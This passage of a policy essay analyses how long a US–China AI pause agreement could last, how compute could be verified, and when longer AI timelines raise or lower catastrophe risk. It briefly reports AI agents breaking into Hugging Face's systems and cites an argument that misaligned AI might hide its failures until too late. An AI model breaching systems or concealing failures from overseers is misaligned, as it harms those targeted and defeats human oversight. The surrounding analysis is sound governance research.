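The window reaches the critical 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but their work would cost more than a government gains by cooperating instead of racing. By month 24, a government that paid for enough monitoring would have a payoff of 0.70, compared with 1.0 from racing.

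A detection standard that is good enough at the start can therefore fail later. If the follower began cheating in month 12 and inspectors took ten months to notice, it would overtake the leader more than a month before they noticed. Each month the leader takes to restart also shortens the agreement by about four months. Cooperation lasts only until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month, and until month 10.9 if it needs two. If the National Institute for Public Policy is right that the American government is slow to call out violations, that delay would matter a great deal.

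The date when cooperation ends depends much more on how fast compute grows than on how fast AI improves. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If progress at full speed from automated programmers to AI that surpasses human scientists took 36 months instead of 18, cooperation would end in month 19.1.

### What lengthens or shortens an agreement

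If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8 of the 36-month pause in Gan's example. By then, the planned restart would be too close for a breakout to succeed first. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

The two governments could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let each other verify it. In Gan's simulations, this lowers the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month mutual pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the game's assumed 10% risk raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, lowers the shortest workable window to 5.44 months, and lets the agreement last until month 25.5. This gain would disappear if verifying the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

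Agreements are harder to sustain between rivals that are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement with such a follower could begin at the original price of monitoring, though one could at half that price. If the leader expected to win 60% of control in a contested race instead of half, the follower would have less to lose by breaking the agreement, and cooperation would end in month 2.9.

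### How far to trust the dates

Gan writes that no evidence guides the payoffs assumed for survival and control, and that the game's costs and risks are also illustrative. The dates show how the parts of the problem fit together and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

The game also assumes that a government loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes the frozen frontier. Gan says the result would change if the only decisive advantage were being first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader did nothing until its scheduled restart in month 36, the follower would pass the frozen frontier. But with nobody left to copy, it would advance too slowly to stay ahead, and the leader would still finish first, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout would not be decisive, so its shrinking catch-up time would no longer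 set the agreement's end date. The dates therefore apply to a world where a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government could use it to attack.

A secret advance by the leader is a separate problem. Gan assumes the follower has 12 months to respond to one. If that period also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation ends in month 12.4.

The catastrophe risks in the game are lower than those in the simulations, where a race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. If the game used the simulated risks, a government that caught its rival cheating would prefer to wait, because joining a race would be too dangerous. It could not credibly threaten to restart until about six months of safety research had made racing safer, and the agreement would hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If racing is much less dangerous, cooperation brings too little benefit to justify monitoring,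 and the agreement fails almost at once. Gan's conclusion that the window shrinks holds under all these changes, but the date cooperation ends varies widely.

### What inspectors could check today

Gan's game represents monitoring as a single number with an assumed cost. In practice, inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres do only what the agreement allows and that nobody is running undeclared ones.

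Compute is the natural thing to monitor. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that frontier training requires compute and that large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Private researchers already do some of this monitoring. Epoch AI finds large data centres through news reports and satellite images, then estimates their computing power using building permits and company statements.

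Inspectors could also start counting chips as soon as they had permission to enter data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes visits in which they count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Most of the other methods in that study, including chips that report their own location and chips that can only run finished models, would need years of research and development. A banned training run can look much like permitted work, and the owner may try to disguise it.

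Inspecting closely enough to see through a disguise could reveal the owner's methods, which is the conflict that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a design intended to avoid this conflict, using an approach similar to the INF Treaty's exit sensor. Devices on a data centre's network record evidence of its traffic, and computers with no outside connection check that evidence, for instance by rerunning some of the work. Simple, secure components control what information gets out. Neither country has to trust chips made by the other.

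No country could rely on such a system yet. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a LessWrong writer who disclaims expertise, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and sending in inspectors. Better verification tools would let the data centres switch back on. Countries could therefore verify a pause now, but at great expense, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre is shut down much more easily than they can confirm that it is only running models for customers.

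Few people are working to lower that price. In August, Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) described a small group of engineers. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, discussed verification methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They found that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before the two countries could agree on practical arrangements.

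### Audits of companies as a rehearsal

Audits inside one country are closer to starting. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the companies in the White House accord will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The companies have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The auditors will not check limits on speed because the accord has none.

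Audits could support a slowdown by checking how companies use compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing, short of switching the chips off, needs such reports because a company could break almost any rule on compute if nobody monitored its use.

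Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work. Each company would log every piece of work its chips do, with the hours used and the purpose. In their example, a company puts 66% of its compute into capability research when it is not pacing and 20% when it is. Dean and Larsen think determined cheating could defeat their basic method, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company allowed 20% could use 26% without being caught. Under the square-root rule that Gan uses, its research would run about 14% faster than agreed. An error of that size would undermine a finely balanced deal between equal competitors, but it would not let a company hide a return to full speed.

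### A draft treaty and its thresholds

MIRI's governance researchers have written the text of a full agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Its main limits are on the number of computing operations in a training run:

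| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10^22 operations | free |

DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 operations, would have exceeded the upper limit. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a group below the chip limit could not easily reach the training limit.

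The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence work, power consumption and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because capabilities could keep rising even if training runs stayed small. The coalition would enforce these restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers. This is the weakest part of the scheme because, unlike chips, new ideas can't be detected by the space or electricity they use.

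Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up the American lead and could leak sensitive information, and that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. They also argue that an agreement between two countries is not enough, because without worldwide enforcement the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Plan A's scheme and its cost

Plan A, under which the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, would let most data centres keep working. Astral Codex Ten explains that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the two countries or in places they can pressure, so inspectors could make sure new chips go only to licensed buyers. Existing chips are mostly in huge data centres, and sales records would help trace the rest. The plan's creators estimate that they could find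 98.5% of existing chips. The two countries would then move the chips to approved sites, where auditors from the other side could check the monitoring equipment.

Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised Kokotajlo's interview for 80,000 Hours, give similar figures. About 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that their owners could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

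If those estimates are right, money will not be the main obstacle. In Gan's example, monitoring uses up 57% of the gains from cooperation on the first day. One per cent of the cost of a data centre would be a much smaller share of what a government stands to gain by avoiding a catastrophic race. But Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring, not what a country loses when inspectors learn its secrets. Plan A reduces that loss by making nearly all research public, though the locations and defences of the most valuable data centres would still be sensitive.

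In Gan's model, a cheating government can use its whole, growing stock of compute. Under Plan A, new chips would go to monitored sites, so a hidden project would have only the chips it started with. If those chips provided 1.5% of the compute that the follower's researchers normally use, the project's own research would run at about 12% of their speed. Gan's constant-speed formula then gives a catch-up time of 26 months instead of 12, assuming the project could copy the leader as easily as before. The window would also stop shrinking with each new shipment of chips.

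### Objections to the estimate for hidden projects

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project running on the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is much longer than the 26 months above because the project would have to do more than match a paused frontier. The plan depends on this estimate, since its pause is meant to end before a hidden project could succeed.

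The 1.5% figure is uncertain. CNAS (2025) searched online marketplaces in China and found listings that implied a stock of about 100,000 export-controlled H100s in December 2024, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. If Chinese companies had 6.7 million chips in total, a stock of that size would be 1.5% of them, so chips from a single illegal market could use up the whole allowance. The plan's supporters reply that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects, which would have many times as much compute.

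A commenter on LessWrong, below the reactions to Plan A that Mowshowitz posted there, objected that a hidden project might discover a way to build powerful AI with far less compute. The reply was that such sudden improvements have rarely been made with much less compute than the leaders have, and that nothing in Plan A makes them more likely. That is a fair answer for the next few years, but it is weaker over ten, because human researchers made the past improvements, and under the plan huge numbers of expert-level AI systems would be doing research for much of that time.

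Plan A's open publication could also help a hidden project, which could use every new method. This is one reason the plan raises capabilities mainly by adding compute, which a hidden project would lack, and holds back improvements in algorithms.

That choice has drawn a different criticism. In *Plan A*, a list of research questions published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) passes on Tom Davidson's objection that the plan piles up "dry tinder". The approved data centres would hold far more compute than researchers could use under the rules, and governments could quickly redirect it if the agreement collapsed. Gan's model shows why this is serious, since growing compute shortens the response window. Larsen suggests limiting compute instead of algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce. The published scenario relies instead on what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured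 compute destruction", the threat that each side could destroy the other's data centres if the agreement broke down. That threat could deter an open breakout, but it would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

The calculation for hidden projects is still a best guess. Larsen writes that team members had different intuitions about it and that it needs more work. Even with a correct estimate, governments would have to judge whether a discrepancy in a chip count was a clerical error or the first sign of a breach. Gan's figures show how much an agreement could lose while they decided.

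### Whether waiting makes verification easier

Extra years before an agreement would give engineers time to finish verification tools. The gain could be large, because two governments that can tell whether a data centre is serving customers or training models could keep income they would lose if they could only verify a complete shutdown. Companies could also practise with audits at home. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one to two years, although *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives longer estimates for most methods. The benefit depends on how much of this work people do in those years, and so far few people are doing it.

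More chips do not always make the inspectors' job harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sites of that size are hard to hide, but chips elsewhere are harder to account for. If inspectors miss 1.5% of all chips, the number they miss doubles whenever the total does, and they cannot easily trace chips sold before anyone was keeping track.

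Training a model of a given capability also takes less computation over time. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 will take 10^24, the draft treaty's upper limit, about two and a half years later. A treaty signed in 2029 with the same limit would allow models as capable as nearly all of Anthropic's from 2026, while one signed earlier and accompanied by limits on research would not. The negotiators could lower the limit, but then they would have to watch many more people. Alexander expects that agreements will become impossible to check once academic computers can train a dangerous AI, since anyone could hide a few such computers. He thinks that is decades away at most.

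The rivals themselves would change as well. If Chinese companies gained compute and relied less on copying, the response window would be shorter on the day of signing. Gan's windows make it possible to calculate how much cheaper monitoring would have to become to make up for this, with everything else in the game unchanged:

| Follower's research when the agreement begins | To start at all | To last one year | To last two years |
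|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of progress from diffusion (Gan's main example) | no change needed | no change needed | 17% cheaper |
| 61% from diffusion | no change needed | 14% cheaper | 48% cheaper |
| 41% from diffusion | no change needed | 33% cheaper | 62% cheaper |
| As much compute as the leader, no diffusion | 36% cheaper | 66% cheaper | 82% cheaper |

Better tools could plausibly halve the price within a few years. That would be enough for a two-year agreement if the follower still relied heavily on copying. If the follower had equal compute, it would be enough to start an agreement but not to keep it for a year. Scher and colleagues reach the same conclusion without a model. They warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely they are to face faster feedback between AI and AI research, the spread of hardware and new sources of chips.

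One or two extra years would probably make verification easier if engineers use them to finish the monitoring equipment. A longer delay would probably make it harder, because the largest gains from better tools come early, while hidden chips, cheaper training and more independent rivals keep adding to the problem. Governments can avoid part of this trade-off by registering chips now, before they agree on any limits, because inspectors can install better monitoring equipment later but can't use it to observe where today's chips went.

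## When longer timelines raise the total risk and when they lower it

Extra years give rivals time to catch up and governments time to reach an agreement. Both effects change the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, so a single calculation can show how large one effect must be to outweigh the other.

### The break-even condition

Let *A* be the chance that governments reach an effective agreement before expert-level AI arrives, meaning one that covers all the leading developers and holds. Let *q* be the risk of catastrophe with such an agreement and *r* the risk without one. Then

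total risk = A·q + (1 − A)·r.

Now compare a short timeline, marked 0, with a long one, marked 1, and assume that *q* is the same on both. Subtracting the short timeline's total from the long one's gives

change in total risk = (1 − A₁)(r₁ − r₀) − (A₁ − A₀)(r₀ − q).

The first product is the harm that extra competition does if no agreement comes. The second is the benefit of the agreements that only the extra years make possible, each of which replaces a risk of r₀ with a risk of q. A longer timeline therefore raises total risk when

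(1 − A₁)(r₁ − r₀) > (A₁ − A₀)(r₀ − q).

Setting the two sides equal and solving for A₁ gives the chance of an agreement at which the effects cancel:

break-even A₁ = A₀ + (1 − A₀)(r₁ − r₀) / (r₁ − q).

If competition adds no risk, r₁ equals r₀ and any improvement in the odds of an agreement makes the longer timeline safer.

In an example with made-up numbers, the short timeline has a 5% chance of an agreement and a 30% risk without one. On the long timeline, closer rivals raise the risk without an agreement to 40%. An agreement cuts the risk to 10% on either timeline. The short timeline's total risk is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 30%, or 29%. The long timeline has the same total risk if its chance of an agreement is about 37%, more than seven times the short timeline's 5%. Its total risk would be 34% if that chance were 20%, and 25% if it were 50%.

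The next table moves one input at a time by five percentage points and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Value in the example | Break-even A₁ if it is five points lower | Break-even A₁ if it is five points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without an agreement, short timeline (r₀) | 30% | 53% | 21% |
| Risk without an agreement, long timeline (r₁) | 40% | 24% | 46% |
| Risk with an agreement (q) | 10% | 32% | 43% |
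| Chance of an agreement, short timeline (A₀) | 5% | 33% | 40% |

The two risks without an agreement matter most, and nobody has measured either. A five-point error in r₀, which is small for this field, moves the break-even by 16 points.

The break-even also depends on the overall level of danger. If the risk without an agreement rose from 60% to 70% instead of from 30% to 40%, the break-even would fall from 37% to 21%, because an agreement would then prevent more harm. So the more dangerous someone considers AI, the more competition they should accept in return for a better chance of a treaty.

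### What extra years of safety research are worth

The example holds the benefit of extra safety research fixed, although that benefit is the main reason many people want longer timelines. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) estimates the size of that benefit and looks for the arrival date of superintelligence that would minimise the total risk of human extinction or a similar permanent disaster, from AI and all other causes.

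McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing such a disaster. He chose a figure between his rough estimate of 90% for a world that had done no alignment work and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century, which assumes people make a serious effort. He then guessed that each year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. He expected more researchers and more relevant experiments to make up for easy discoveries running out.

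The weakest part of this estimate is its assumption that risk falls by the same amount each year. Cutting a risk from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so each early year may lower the risk by more than one point and each late year by less.

McAleese weighed this gain against the other dangers that an aligned superintelligence could remove. Some, such as asteroids and nuclear war, add a little risk every year. He put their total at 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of the gain from a year of research. Others, such as engineered pandemics, come with new technologies. Using Ord's estimates, he put their combined risk at about 8% this century, close to the 10% for AI. He concluded that humanity should not delay superintelligence for hundreds of years, but that one more year of delay would probably still help.

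His own numbers support a stronger conclusion. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. When the risk from AI is 50%, a year's delay raises the chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence from 50% to 51%, a proportional gain of 2%. Delay therefore lowers the total risk as long as other dangers stay below about 2% a year, twice the limit of roughly 1% that McAleese uses.

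The paper discusses competition but doesn't quantify it. McAleese expects cheaper hardware to let more organisations build superintelligence, including some that cannot afford safety teams, and a larger group to be harder to coordinate. He would rather slow hardware progress than rush AI to avoid this. His conclusion depends on *r* falling by a point a year, so it would reverse if competition added more than a point a year to *r* and the odds of an agreement stayed the same.

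Suppose the long timeline in the worked example is ten years longer. At McAleese's rate, research removes 2% of the starting risk each year, or 0.6 percentage points when the starting risk is 30%. Ten years of research then lower r₁ from 40% to 34%, and the break-even chance of an agreement falls from 37% to 21%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), finds that the best delay is longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and there is no reason to keep waiting once very fast research has lowered the risk. For most settings of the model, the best delay is a single-digit number of years. Bostrom counts the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day without the medicine that superintelligence might provide, so his model favors shorter delays than one that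 counts only catastrophes.

The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. Bostrom often favours moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed that alignment research gains as much from one month during takeoff as from ten months before it. By that estimate, research would gain nothing from a ten-year delay if unused computing power built up in the meantime and shortened takeoff by one year. Forethought expects later takeoffs to be slower, in which case a delay would add time both before and during takeoff.

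### Agreements that fail, and inputs that move together

The sum assumes that an agreement holds, but some would collapse. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a collapse could leave the world in more danger than if nobody had signed, because a party that broke the agreement could use every banned software technique at once. The number of companies and countries able to do this would also grow during the 2030s. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo estimates that a race after a failed deal could start with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as a race with no earlier deal. He proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal.

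A July review of the plan on LessWrong, *plan a by ai 2040*, replies that the danger depends on both the speed of the fast phase and how much people know about alignment when it begins. Researchers would have learned more by then, which would reduce the danger. The review adds that the people and AI systems involved would have some influence over the speed, so it need not reach the maximum.

If a failed agreement does leave more danger behind, the longer timeline needs a much higher chance of an agreement to break even. Suppose that 30% of agreements collapse and that the risk after a collapse is 50%. The average risk with an agreement is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%, or 22%, and the break-even A₁ rises from 37% to 58%. If half of all agreements collapsed, the average risk with an agreement would be 30%, the same as with no agreement on the short timeline, and the longer timeline could break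 even only if an agreement were certain.

The inputs also depend on one another. If near-parity makes rivals more willing to sign an agreement, it raises *A* as well as *r*. In the example, the chance of an agreement has to rise by 3.2 points to offset each point that competition adds to the risk without one, so a shrinking lead would reduce total risk only if it made an agreement much more likely. New developers would probably raise *r* by adding pressure to the race and lower *A* by adding parties to the negotiations. If the risk without an agreement rose to 40% while the chance of an agreement fell from 5% to 3%, total risk would go from 29% to 39%.

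Governments also influence both inputs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States could provoke it into doing so. If that is right, a government that spends the extra years trying to win would raise *r* and lower *A*, though it could have used those years to do the opposite.

### How people have judged the balance

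In the replies to *Are short timelines actually bad?*, two commenters had one of the few direct exchanges on whether better governance outweighs extra competition. The first, who most feared unsolved technical problems and commercial pressure, thought a long timeline with a fast takeoff was safest, the reverse of Altman's choice. The second replied that a slower takeoff would bring warning shots (early, visible failures that prompt action), and that better governance would then ease the pressure to rush. The first accepted this effect but doubted it would outweigh the additional time for competition, without giving reasons or claiming to be confident.

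They were discussing years of takeoff rather than the years before it, but the sum works the same way for both. The sceptic thought r₁ − r₀ was large compared with A₁ − A₀. The competition was mainly between companies, since the sceptic believed American companies were several years ahead of China but had much smaller leads over one another. The other commenter's case depends on how much A₁ rises after a warning shot.

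The summer of 2026 offers some evidence about that. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, leading executives called for a slowdown and six companies signed an accord with the White House, but neither Washington nor Beijing accepted any limit on speed. One incident changed what people said, and a worse one might do more. But Kokotajlo argues that capable AI systems with the wrong goals might hide their failures until it was too late to respond. The most dangerous failures would then give no warning and would not improve *A*.

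A third reply roughly supported slowing down. Its writer suspected that longer timelines bring more developers, which seemed bad overall, but was unsure how much this mattered. The writer would have changed this verdict if a danger left out of the calculation, such as biological risk, had turned out to be much larger than the extra AI risk from hurrying. McAleese made the same comparison in 2022.

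A commenter on the other 2023 post favoured speeding up, using invented odds for two worlds. In the first, alignment is hard and takeoff is fast whatever companies do, so speeding up lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the second, alignment is only tricky and the main danger is unused computing power, or overhang, so speeding up raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. If the worlds are equally likely, the chance of survival is 25% with speeding up and 3% with delay. Nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that overhang makes survival in the second world ten times less likely with delay. Expert-level AI now looks much closer than it did in 2023, and developers have since spent heavily on compute, so there is less reason to expect such a large overhang unless a treaty stops training while chip production continues.

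The AI Futures Project supports delay for a reason that most of the others do not mention: it expects the winner of the present race to have little lead and not to slow down alone. If so, r₀ is already high, and a longer timeline can reduce safety only a little. Averaging Lifland's risk estimates for the four alternatives to Plan A, weighted by the midpoint of each one's probability range, gives an r₀ of about 65%. If the present chance of an agreement is 10%, which is within the group's range of 5 to 20%, and competition raised *r* by ten points, the break-even A₁ would be 25% with Kokotajlo's 15% risk under Plan A and 29% with Lifland's 28%. Both are above the top of the group's range but well below the 37% in the first example.

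Mia's estimates for Forethought show the two effects crossing. They cover the risk that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources, assuming AI itself has not taken over. The table multiplies each country's chance of becoming dominant by the chance that its dominance leads to this outcome.

| Full automation of AI research | Through American dominance | Through Chinese dominance | Sum |
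|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85% × 22% = 19% | 10% × 50% = 5% | 24% |
| 2035 | 55% × 10% = 6% | 30% × 50% = 15% | 21% |
| 2045 | 35% × 7% = 2% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 27% |

Mia's own rounded totals are 24%, 20% and 25%. As timelines lengthen, the Chinese part rises and the American part falls, because a slower takeoff and a better-prepared world make a coup harder. The total is lowest for the middle date, but that result depends heavily on the guess that Chinese dominance would lead to extreme concentration of power half the time.

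The effect of timelines on how good the future would be without AI takeover can matter more than their effect on the risk of catastrophe. Forethought considers a future without takeover worth at least 55% more if full automation arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2045. On that estimate, a 70% chance of avoiding takeover in 2035 would have a higher expected value than a 100% chance in 2045.

### Delays of two, ten and thirty years

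The table uses the sum to show how many percentage points competition could add to *r* before a delay increased total risk. It starts from the example's short timeline, with a total risk of 29%, and assumes that each year of research lowers *r* by 0.6 points and does not change *q*.

| Delay | Chance of an agreement stays at 5% | Rises to 20% | Rises to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 | 5.0 | 12.9 |
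| 10 years | 6.0 | 9.8 | 17.7 |
| 30 years | 18.0 | 21.8 | 29.7 |

A **two-year** delay would move expert-level AI from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029. Chinese companies would still be short of advanced memory, and few new developers could reach the frontier in that time. Gan's work suggests that a somewhat closer rival adds little pressure by itself. Two years would be long enough to build verification equipment and would include the start of a new American presidency, but no major Cold War arms treaty went from first talks to signature that fast. Competition would probably add less than the five points in the middle column, and perhaps less than the 1.2 points in the first.

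The assumed research rate may also be too low for these years, since researchers would be working on nearly dangerous systems with a lot of help from AI. Kokotajlo thinks that a few months are not enough to align a superintelligence, and that it will probably take more than a year. A two-year delay therefore looks likely to lower total risk if it applies to all the leading developers. If only American companies stopped for two years, they would lose their lead, which recent measurements put at two to ten months.

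**Ten years** gives the closest result. It is long enough to negotiate any of the Cold War treaties, including START, which took nine years. It also takes the race past 2030, when Chinese memory production may have grown tenfold and American dominance becomes less certain. The number of serious developers matters most. In Gan's model, a third racing company raised the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points and a fourth by six. Compared with the figures in the table, the increase from a fourth company would cancel the whole benefit of ten years of research if the odds of an agreement did not improve, and an increase as large as the third company's would outweigh even a 40% chance of an agreement.

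Diplomacy could still make a ten-year delay lower total risk. With a 10% chance of a political opening each year, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 65%. If half of those openings led to an effective agreement, A₁ would be about a third, and competition could add about 14 points of risk before the delay raised total risk. In the case where one serious competitor had joined the race, the delay would then lower total risk if governments had prepared an agreement in advance, but not if they had done nothing to prepare.

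A **thirty-year** delay has the largest margin in the table, but also the least reliable. Most of it comes from the 18 points for research, which assume that progress never slows. Other dangers would offset a small part of it, about 2.5 points at McAleese's average rate. Forethought warns that engineered pandemics and wars between great powers could make the years just before superintelligence unusually dangerous. Mia's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe other than AI takeover rises only modestly, from 3% if full automation comes in 2027 to 5% if it comes in 2045.

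Cheap computing is the larger threat to the margin. In McAleese's worst case, anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer. No one could then verify an agreement between governments, so *A* would fall just as the number of possible racers became very large. Alexander thinks dangerous training will become this easy to hide within decades at most. For a thirty-year delay to lower total risk, governments would have to reach the agreement in the first half of that period, while inspectors could still find the chips, and the agreement would have to restrict research and hardware for the rest of the thirty years.
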